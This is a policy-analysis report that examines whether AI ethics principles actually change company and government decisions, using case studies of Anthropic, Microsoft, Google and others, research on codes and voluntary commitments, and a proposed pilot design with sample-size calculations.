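Anthropic's losses came from keeping the limits if the appeals court is right, but largely from defending them in public if Lin is. In the second case, Anthropic might have lost little more than the contract if it had refused quietly. The question is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

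Amodei's statement also mentions that Anthropic stopped firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude, and Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue as a result. The cause of this decision is harder to isolate, because US security policy also favored such restrictions.

### Microsoft's refused facial-recognition sales

In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down two facial-recognition deals. In the first, a Californian law enforcement agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that police would end up holding innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, according to Claims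 Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). The second deal was for cameras across the capital of a country rated not free, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*.

The Californian refusal closely fits the fairness principle, because the software was less accurate for some groups than for others. Microsoft also gave up a sale, of unknown value. But the account comes from Smith, who was describing the company's good conduct to an audience interested in human-centred AI. He didn't name the agency, so outsiders can't ask it what it requested or how Microsoft replied. Microsoft would also have faced terrible publicity if officers had detained the wrong people because of its software.

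Microsoft's broader ban the following year is weaker evidence that principles change decisions. On 11 June 2020, Smith said the company wouldn't sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on the technology that was grounded in human rights. But *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before, and that IBM had stopped selling the technology earlier that week. Three competitors are unlikely to have reached the same ethical conclusion independently within days of each other, so the national protests over police violence and the competitors' announcements explain the timing much better than a principle does.

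### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference

In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew features that guessed a person's emotional state, age and gender from an image of their face. Customers were already using these features, so this is a rare case in which the earlier plan is clear. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones had until 30 June 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*. Microsoft also limited access to facial recognition, which companies such as Uber used to check that drivers matched their accounts.

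Microsoft announced the changes together with its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document that followed a review begun two years earlier, Fortune (2022) reported. Its reasons included privacy and the potential for discrimination. It also said that experts didn't agree on what emotions are, and that nobody could reliably infer them from facial expressions in general. That last reason makes it harder to attribute the decision to Microsoft's principles, because a product that can't do what its name suggests is a commercial risk even without any principles. However, customers were still using the features, and Microsoft could have kept selling them.

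Outside criticism is a strong rival explanation for the withdrawal. Hill (2022) wrote in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had argued for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive and that companies shouldn't sell it. Microsoft acknowledged some of these criticisms. The criticism may have affected the product through the standard, in which case both contributed. An internal record of who first proposed the withdrawal, and when, would help settle this.

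The withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded, because Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility tools. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the commitment to retire emotion inference covered only Azure Face services, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis for other systems. The decision counts as "restricted" if the use case is emotion inference, and as "altered" if it is the whole face-analysis service.

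### Google's decision not to sell facial recognition

In December 2018, Google said its cloud business had chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition "before working through important technology and policy questions". It presented this as an example of its AI principles guiding what it built, and contrasted itself with "some other companies". It was unclear what the questions were, as ITPro's *Google Cloud says it won't sell general facial recognition software* noted, so nobody outside Google could tell when it had answered them.

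There is no sign that Google had earlier planned to launch such a service, so it is unclear what the policy changed. Google probably gave up some sales, unless its product was so far behind its competitors' that few customers would have bought it anyway. The limits on its later celebrity-recognition tool suggest that the policy had some lasting effect on design.

Employee protests may have mattered more than Google's principles in ending its work on Project Maven, a military contract involving computer vision for drones. DevClass' *“Only good AI from now on,” promises Google* connected the announcement of the principles with staff protests over that work the same year. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC, Google wrote the principles in response to the outcry over Maven and didn't renew the contract. The same protests led to both,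 so the principles explain little of the decision to end Maven.

### Stops that had other causes

Many AI projects end for ordinary reasons, even when they also have an ethical problem. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had been building software since 2014 to rate job applicants, and that the software had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters also reported that the software often recommended unqualified people and that executives had lost hope in the project, so a fairness principle was not necessarily the reason. Discrimination law also applied, and the decision came about two years before the OECD or Australia adopted any AI principles.

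The UK's Department for Work and Pensions shelved at least six AI prototypes, the Guardian reported in January 2025. Officials said it was difficult to make such systems scalable and reliable and to test them thoroughly. Reliability is one of Australia's eight AI principles, but any software buyer wants it, so these stops don't show that a principle changed the decisions.

Commonwealth Bank decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision in August 2025. The Finance Sector Union had taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were increasing. The bank apologised and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the roles. Union pressure and busy phone lines are enough to explain the reversal.

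It is harder to say why NAB's facial-recognition cash machine was halted. The bank and Microsoft presented it in 2018 as a proof of concept, and many proofs of concept never become products, so the reason is best treated as unknown.

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a legal cause. It withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 and restored them on 1 July. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to a Lawfare analysis published that October.

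### Google's deleted list

Google's 2018 principles included a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Bicheno, 2025). It ruled out, among other things, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The company instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

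Google may have adapted its rules to a changed world. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, described a global competition for AI leadership amid complicated geopolitics. Google had written the list during a staff revolt, and the technology has changed enormously since then. A general ban on weapons also covers uses that many people would defend. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" even as he refused the Pentagon's terms.

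The other reading is that Google dropped the rule when it began to limit what the company wanted to do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's interest in military work predated the inauguration. A letter to the company published by Senator Markey's office cites a 2021 article about Google's efforts to win over the Pentagon, and criticises Google's blog post for referring to the changes only vaguely.

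Both readings could be correct, because changes in the world may have made the rule more of a burden. A company also has little reason to delete a rule that never restricts it, so the deletion is some evidence that the list had constrained Google, or was about to. A record of proposals Google rejected because of the list would be much better evidence, and would show what the company is now free to build.

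Google's replacement makes the second reading somewhat more likely. A company that wanted to update its ban on weapons could have written a narrower one, for example allowing defensive systems but not fully autonomous ones. Anthropic did something similar when it gave up most of its restrictions under pressure but kept two. Google instead replaced its prohibitions with a process of oversight and due diligence, which a company can apply to almost any product, including a weapon.

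The old list would also have been hard to reconcile with the terms the Pentagon later demanded. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, and by February Google was reportedly close to a deal. But the order came 11 months after Google deleted the list, so this demand can't have been the reason for the deletion.

### What separates the convincing cases

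| Decision | Plan before | Outcome | Stated reason | Main rival explanation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google doesn't sell general facial recognition, December 2018 | Unknown | Unknown; restricted if it had planned to sell | Unresolved questions, under its principles | Staff protests | Possible sales |
| Microsoft refuses two deals, disclosed April 2019 | Customers wanted to buy | Restricted | Unequal errors and human rights | Reputation | Two sales of unknown value |
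| Microsoft withdraws emotion inference, June 2022 | Already on sale | Restricted | Privacy, discrimination and weak science | Outside criticism | Some sales, after a year's notice |
| Anthropic keeps two limits, February 2026 | Pentagon wanted no limits | Restricted | Democratic values; unreliability | Publicity | Pentagon contracts, and billions by its own estimate |
| Amazon drops its recruiting tool, by early 2017 | Rate job applicants | Stopped | Executives lost hope in it | Discrimination law | Development costs |
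| NAB halts its cash machine, by 2021 | Proof of concept | Stopped | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK welfare department shelves prototypes, reported January 2025 | Wider use if they worked | Stopped | Reliability and scaling | None needed | Development costs |
| Commonwealth Bank reverses job cuts, August 2025 | Cut 45 jobs | Jobs restored | Misjudged its staffing needs | Union action | Wages it had hoped to save |
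| Anthropic withdraws two models, June 2026 | Already released | Withdrawn for under three weeks | Export controls | None needed | Lost sales |

Anthropic's decision to keep its limit on surveillance is the most convincing evidence here that principles change decisions. Amazon and the UK welfare department went further and stopped projects completely, but for reasons that would apply to any disappointing software.

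The cases differ mainly in who documented what the company would otherwise have done. Anthropic's account of what it refused held up in a lawsuit in which its opponent had strong reason to challenge it. Microsoft's emotion features were already on the market, so anyone could see what it withdrew. Outsiders have to trust Smith's account of the refused police deal, and they don't know whether Google's 2018 decision changed any existing plan.

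It also helps if a rule is specific enough for someone to demand its removal. The Pentagon could object to a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but it would have had little reason to object to a commitment to "human-centred values", which it could have interpreted as it liked. A retreat from a specific rule is also easier to see. Reporters noticed within a day when Google deleted its list, but they would probably have missed it if Google had kept a general principle and interpreted it more loosely.

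## Studies that test whether principles change conduct

Cases of stopped and restricted projects rarely show what the company would have done without its principles. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing people who read a code of ethics with people who didn't, or companies that joined a programme with companies that stayed out. Others have scored companies from outside or interviewed the staff who have to apply the principles. Most of these studies find that principles change little by themselves, though several could easily have missed a modest effect.

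### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the most direct test, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced US developers to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

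Each participant then decided what to do in 11 hypothetical cases. In one, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to download the data, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, among either students or professionals.

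The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code doesn't have a large effect, but weaker evidence that it has none. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed a difference of ten percentage points in any one case. In a case about collecting users' data, 59% of professionals with the code chose a particular option, compared with 46% of those without it, and the students differed in the same direction. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in one of 11 cases, but a larger study might have found a real effect there.

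The control group also received an ethical message, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement of good intentions. Participants also had nothing to lose, and a questionnaire can't test whether a developer at work would ignore the code because of a deadline or find it useful to quote to a manager who wanted to cut corners.

One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software lowered cars' emissions only when it detected a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from news stories than from codes. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The scandal also cost Volkswagen billions of dollars, so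 the 19 students may have been thinking about punishment as much as ethics.

Several earlier experiments in other fields found that a code reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment with people who build AI. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They concluded that organisations don't apply ethical guidelines enough in daily work, but they had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how the same people would have worked without guidelines.

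### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting the results, and protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

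The average score was 53%, and the range ran from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.)

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ a lot from what they do. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good security reasons not to. Companies could also earn points too easily. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that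 produce either.

Even complete information about the companies' conduct wouldn't show that the commitments had changed it. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They couldn't test this because they had no scores from before the companies signed and didn't score any companies that never signed. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

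There seems to be no later edition of this scoring, but others have checked a narrower promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories hadn't published one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded 16 companies on the same promise and gave six an F and none higher than a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

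A missing framework is much clearer evidence of a broken promise than a low White House score, because the company promised to publish one. But a published framework is only an added procedure until someone shows that it affected a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits.

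The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety more generally. It gave Anthropic the highest grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Repeated scoring can at least show that a company changed, although a company's rank can also improve because its competitors got worse.

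### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides a better comparison, because the US government collects pollution data from both companies that made a voluntary commitment and companies that didn't. The industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after disasters such as the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes of practice. They had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target. They also assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

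King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry.

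Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of the industry. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

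Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after the programme began than before, although the industry as a whole did. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the programme could have looked like a great success without a comparison with non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that hadn't joined, in which case it changed the conduct of non-members rather than members.

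The study relies on emissions data that companies report themselves, and members may have reported theirs more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The data also don't show whether members had fewer accidents or treated their workers better.

### What audits and sanctions add

Without outside checks on a voluntary programme, a company with a bad record can join to improve its image, and a member can complete the paperwork without doing the expensive work. Companies may also leave the effort to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

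Audits make it harder for companies to exaggerate, and sanctions give them a reason to fix what auditors find. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute twice gave its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which could then carry out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Operators had good reason to take the institute's findings seriously. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all the difference between the two programmes.

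King and Lenox proposed ISO 14000, a set of environmental management standards, as another comparison because plants can seek certification. But like Microsoft's AI management certificates, this certification covers management, not results, so a well-managed plant with easy targets could pass and still release a lot of toxic waste.

The Responsible Care results also come from an early version of the programme. By 2002 it had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to a response to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

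### What scientists did with Australia's principles

Interviews can cover decisions that emissions data and published documents leave out. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked about the eight principles that companies had tried out in the government's trial. They gave each participant a summary beforehand and focused on the three or four principles most relevant to that person's work.

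Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in ten, contestability in eight and human-centred values in only three. Participants most often raised principles that overlap with good engineering practice. That may partly reflect their work, since the need for an appeals process is less obvious for a model of crops than for a model of loan applicants.

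One participant described splitting genetic data between several computers, so that each uses only part of a genome. This helps protect privacy, but the participant said the reason was efficiency: "Not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient". A published case study could easily have presented the same design as an application of the privacy principle.

Some participants did describe limits on their projects. One had chosen data with no privacy concerns because sensitive data is difficult to work with. Another said that access to data sometimes determines whether a project continues. These limits affect what scientists build, but the conditions set by data owners and research ethics committees explain them at least as well as the government's principles do.

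Sanderson and colleagues recruited volunteers from one organisation, and half of the interviews lasted 37 minutes or less. The researchers asked participants how the principles related to their work, which encourages them to match what they already do to a principle. They didn't ask what participants would have done without the principles.

### Who can delay a launch

At technology companies, ethics staff usually have to persuade someone else to change a product. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 US professionals who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics. Both studies found that ethics staff had little formal authority over products and depended on support from senior leaders and cooperation from product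 teams.

The product teams were mostly friendly, and one interviewee told Ali and colleagues that everyone was happy to help. But the companies organised their work around launches, so concerns that would delay a launch risked going unaddressed. The companies also rewarded measurable results, and a harm that never happened is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated ethics staff from the colleagues they had persuaded. People who objected took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

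Ethics staff had more success introducing procedures, such as documentation, software tools and formal steps before a release. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that these often had little effect on the direction of the product, which is the decoupling that sociologists describe. Staff could get a product changed more easily when they presented an ethical problem as a regulatory risk or a quality defect. They had much more trouble with harms that were neither. For example, a lender's app might be legal and work perfectly while encouraging people to borrow more than they need.

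This makes companies' records harder to interpret. If an employee worried about fairness has to call the problem a quality defect to get it fixed, the minutes will probably record it as that. Someone who looks only at the stated reason would miss the influence of the fairness principle. So principles may contribute to more changes than the records suggest, but mostly to changes the company also had a business or legal reason to make.

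Neither study shows how often launches were delayed or changed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, and ethics staff may remember the arguments they lost better than the ones they won. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that weren't implemented. That figure would include an auditor who had one suggestion out of 50 rejected, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignored.

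### New York City's law on hiring software

Making a rule compulsory doesn't necessarily solve these problems. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have been audited for bias and the employer has notified applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must repeat the audit every year and the employer must publish a summary. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

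The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But the city only requires employers to publish the ratios, and doesn't prohibit tools with low ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because many may not have used an automated hiring tool or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule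 other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

One employer reported that, to comply with the law, it had chosen not to use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. This changed decision counts as "restricted" on the outcome scale. Its cause is clearer than in almost any case from the voluntary pilots, although the only evidence is the employer's own account. It doesn't show that applicants were treated more fairly, because the people who replaced the software may have been more biased.

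The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short of that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer might reasonably fear that a bad result would lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later studied a larger set of 116 reports that were public by November 2024, but that set has the same problem if employers can keep the worst audits private.

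The city hasn't done much to find missing audits. The state comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

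### How far the findings apply to national pilots

The studies differ in whether they could have revealed a stopped or restricted project at all.

| Study | Comparison | Could it have revealed a stopped or restricted project? |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Developers with and without a code | Only as a hypothetical choice |
| Wang and colleagues | Promises and published evidence | Only if the company had published it |
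| King and Lenox | Members and non-members | No, only its effect on emissions |
| Sanderson and colleagues | None | Yes, if a participant described it |
| Ali and colleagues; Ahlawat and colleagues | None | Yes, if a participant described it |
| *Null Compliance* | The law's requirements and employers' websites | Yes, through the follow-up survey |

The studies broadly agree that a general commitment does little when a company can ignore it without consequence. New York's experience suggests that a penalty also does little if companies can decide that a rule doesn't cover them and nobody checks.

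The ACM experiment applies least directly to the pilots because its participants read a general code, whereas Australian officials answered detailed questions about their own projects. Answering such questions can lead someone to notice a specific risk in time to fix it, so the experiment doesn't contradict the changes that some agencies reported in their survey.

Responsible Care is much closer to the OECD's reporting framework, since its members also set many of their own targets and described their own progress. But the chemical programme attracted heavier polluters, while the companies in Australia's trial chose tools they considered low-risk or benign, so selection may bias the results in the opposite direction. If researchers compared those tools with other companies' AI, the volunteers would probably look better even if the principles had changed nothing. Researchers would also lack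 data, because no government collects figures on unfair AI decisions as the United States does on toxic emissions.

The findings from interviews with ethics staff probably apply better to the company pilots than to government agencies, which have deadlines but don't compete to launch products. In New York, an employer can avoid an audit by deciding that its software plays only a minor part in hiring. Companies in the pilots and government agencies have similar discretion. The companies chose which systems to discuss, and agencies rate their own projects, where a low rating lets an agency skip most of the assessment.

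## How to run a pilot that could answer the question

A pilot could show whether AI principles change decisions if it recorded what each organisation planned, what it ended up doing, and what similar organisations did without the principles. None of the pilots so far has recorded all three. An official or a company board could do so with these steps:

1. Register every project as soon as someone proposes it, before any ethical review. Record the intended design, users, budget and launch date, and don't let anyone edit the entry later.
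2. Include a person or committee with the power to refuse a project, and give them enough time to decide. Legal review never finished in Australia's 2024 agency pilot.
3. When a project launches or ends, place it on the five-point outcome scale and add a reason code: principle, law, cost, poor performance, outside pressure or other.
4. Have outsiders score a sample of the projects again.
5. Check every project a year later.
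6. Publish how many projects reached each stage and what happened to them there, even if every name stays secret. AI Singapore, for example, could do this for its four stages.

### Adapting an existing form

The ACT Government's *AI Assurance Framework*, a draft form for public servants in the Australian Capital Territory, is a good starting point because stopping the project is one of its standard results. A team answers questions about each of Australia's eight principles, then decides whether to continue as is, continue with additional safeguards, or stop. For many questions, such as whether the team considered a solution without AI, answering "no" means pausing the project.

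"Continue with treatments" is too broad for a pilot, because it could mean removing a sensitive feature or only writing a monitoring plan. The pilot should split it into "restricted", "altered" and "procedure added". It should also record the planned design and launch date alongside the expected benefits, which the ACT Government already wants teams to write down before they start.

Organisers should try their form on a few imaginary projects first. The ACT draft has a question about whether a system could cause significant or irreversible harm. A team that answers "yes" goes on to the next question, while a team whose system is live has to pause if it answers "no or unclear". This is presumably a copying error, but a team that followed the draft literally would carry on with the more dangerous project.

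### Recording reasons and checking the scores

The project team and the reviewer should choose reason codes separately, and the log should show who first raised the problem. Ethics staff sometimes present an ethical concern as a quality defect to get it fixed, so a single code could hide the principle's influence. The log should also record whether a change added or removed protection. Otherwise, a company that reduced human review, as IBM did, would count the same as one that increased it.

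The outside scorers need the original documents. In 2024 some Australian agencies shared their completed assessments with the DTA, but the pilot didn't require them to. A new pilot should require this. The scorers should examine every stopped or restricted project and perhaps a quarter of the others, without knowing which organisations were using the framework.

Organisers should then compare the scorers' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If two people each mark 70% of projects as unchanged, they would agree on 58% of projects by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement on 76% would therefore be only 18 percentage points better than chance.

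The check after a year would show whether the organisation had revived cancelled projects under another name or extended limited launches to everyone. The DTA's pilot was too short for this, and no system in it changed enough to need a second assessment.

### Start some organisations later

Organisers can't tell from even a perfect log how many projects would have changed without the framework. To find out, they should randomly choose half of the organisations to apply the framework now and have the rest start a year later. Both groups should register their projects and report outcomes from the first day. A new law or a scandal during the year would affect both groups, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

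Assigning whole organisations is better than assigning single projects, because colleagues talk and someone who has used the framework on one project will remember it on the next. Projects that the later group registers during its waiting year should stay under the old process until they launch or end. Existing laws and safety checks would still apply to them.

The waiting organisations could also fill in an ordinary project form of similar length, with questions about budget and security. Otherwise, the pilot might measure the effect of making people stop and answer any questions at all.

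The comparison is also a check on the reason codes. Suppose 40% of projects change with the framework and 20% change without it. About half of the changes in the first group would then have happened anyway. If teams attribute nearly all of that group's changes to the framework, they are overstating its effect.

A government about to make an assessment compulsory could use the same design by randomly choosing which agencies start first. The results would show the effect of a compulsory assessment, though, and a voluntary one might change fewer decisions.

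### How many projects a pilot needs

Suppose the organisers want to detect a rise in substantive changes (stopped, restricted or altered) from 20% of projects to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement, 0.84 for the second, and the average of the two rates, 30%:

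n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.4 − 0.2)²

This gives about 81.1, so the pilot needs 82 projects in each group, or 164 altogether. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 30%, would require about 294 projects per group.

These figures assume that every project is independent, but projects in the same organisation share managers, lawyers and habits. Ten projects from one cautious bank therefore provide less information than ten from different banks. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if projects from the same organisation are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all turn out the same way. The required number of projects increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of projects per organisation and r is the correlation.

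With five projects per organisation and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, which raises the number of projects from 82 to 115. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI projects, so the table uses two possible values.

| Projects per organisation | Needed in each group if the correlation is 0.1 | Needed in each group if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 organisations, 92 projects | 50 organisations, 100 projects |
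| 5 | 23 organisations, 115 projects | 30 organisations, 150 projects |
| 10 | 16 organisations, 160 projects | 23 organisations, 230 projects |
| 20 | 12 organisations, 240 projects | 20 organisations, 400 projects |

Recruiting more organisations helps much more than collecting more projects from each. If the correlation is 0.1 and each group has only eight organisations, no number of projects is enough. The DTA's 21 agencies would have allowed about ten organisations in each group. With ten, each organisation would need 41 projects, but the agencies in the DTA's pilot averaged about two.

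A pilot with 46 organisations and five projects from each is ambitious but plausible, since more than 50 organisations have pledged to report to the OECD. The organisers should recruit a few extra organisations in case some leave, and announce before the pilot starts which outcomes will count as changes, so that nobody can choose the most flattering definition afterwards.

### A one-page report for a loan-scoring project

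The ACT Government lists a loan application system among its examples of AI risk. Here is how a fictional lender might complete a one-page report on such a system.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project and group | Loan scoring, project 17; lender applies the framework from January 2027 |
| Registered | 1 February 2027, before any ethical review |
| Intended design | Software scores every personal loan application and automatically rejects low scores |
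| Intended launch and budget | 1 September 2027; $900,000 approved |
| Problem found | The software would have rejected 18% of casual workers who repaid past loans, compared with 7% of permanent employees who repaid |
| Who raised it, and when | A data scientist, on 12 May, while answering the fairness questions |
| Who could refuse | The credit risk committee |
| Decision | Employees decide on casual workers with low scores; the software no longer counts recent employers |
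| Outcome | Altered, with more protection |
| Main reason | Team: principle (fairness). Reviewer: principle (fairness) |
| Contributing reasons | Team: none. Reviewer: outside pressure, because a consumer group had criticised a competitor |
| Evidence on other causes | Legal advice of 2 May that the original design was lawful; test report showing that it met its accuracy target |
| Cost | Launch six weeks late; $140,000 a year for staff |
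| Outside score | Altered |
| Check after one year | Employees had approved 120 of 400 casual workers with low scores; design unchanged |

This would be strong evidence that the fairness principle changed a decision, because the lender recorded its original plan and had no clear legal or technical reason to abandon it. The evidence would be weaker if the last entry showed that employees had approved only two of the 400 applicants, because the review would then look more like an added procedure than a changed decision.

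The reviewer's comment about the consumer group leaves some doubt about what caused the project changes. A single report can't settle this, but if lenders that haven't started using the framework read the same criticism and change fewer projects, the framework is a better explanation than the criticism.

### Confidentiality, drop-outs and staged refusals

Publishing only totals would address most companies' worries about exposing unreleased products. Government agencies have a harder problem because, as the ACT Government warns its teams, the public may be able to obtain what they write through freedom of information requests. Officials who expect this may write very little, so a government should decide in advance which parts of the log will be open to requests.

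Some volunteers will leave, possibly because the framework is about to make them lose a profitable project. The organisers should keep every organisation in its original group, publish the number of missing results, and show how much those results could change the findings. Suppose the framework group has 115 projects and 15 have no result. If 40 of the other 100 changed, the share of all 115 that changed is between 35% and 48%, depending on what happened to the missing ones. Even 35% would be well above the 20% in the comparison group.

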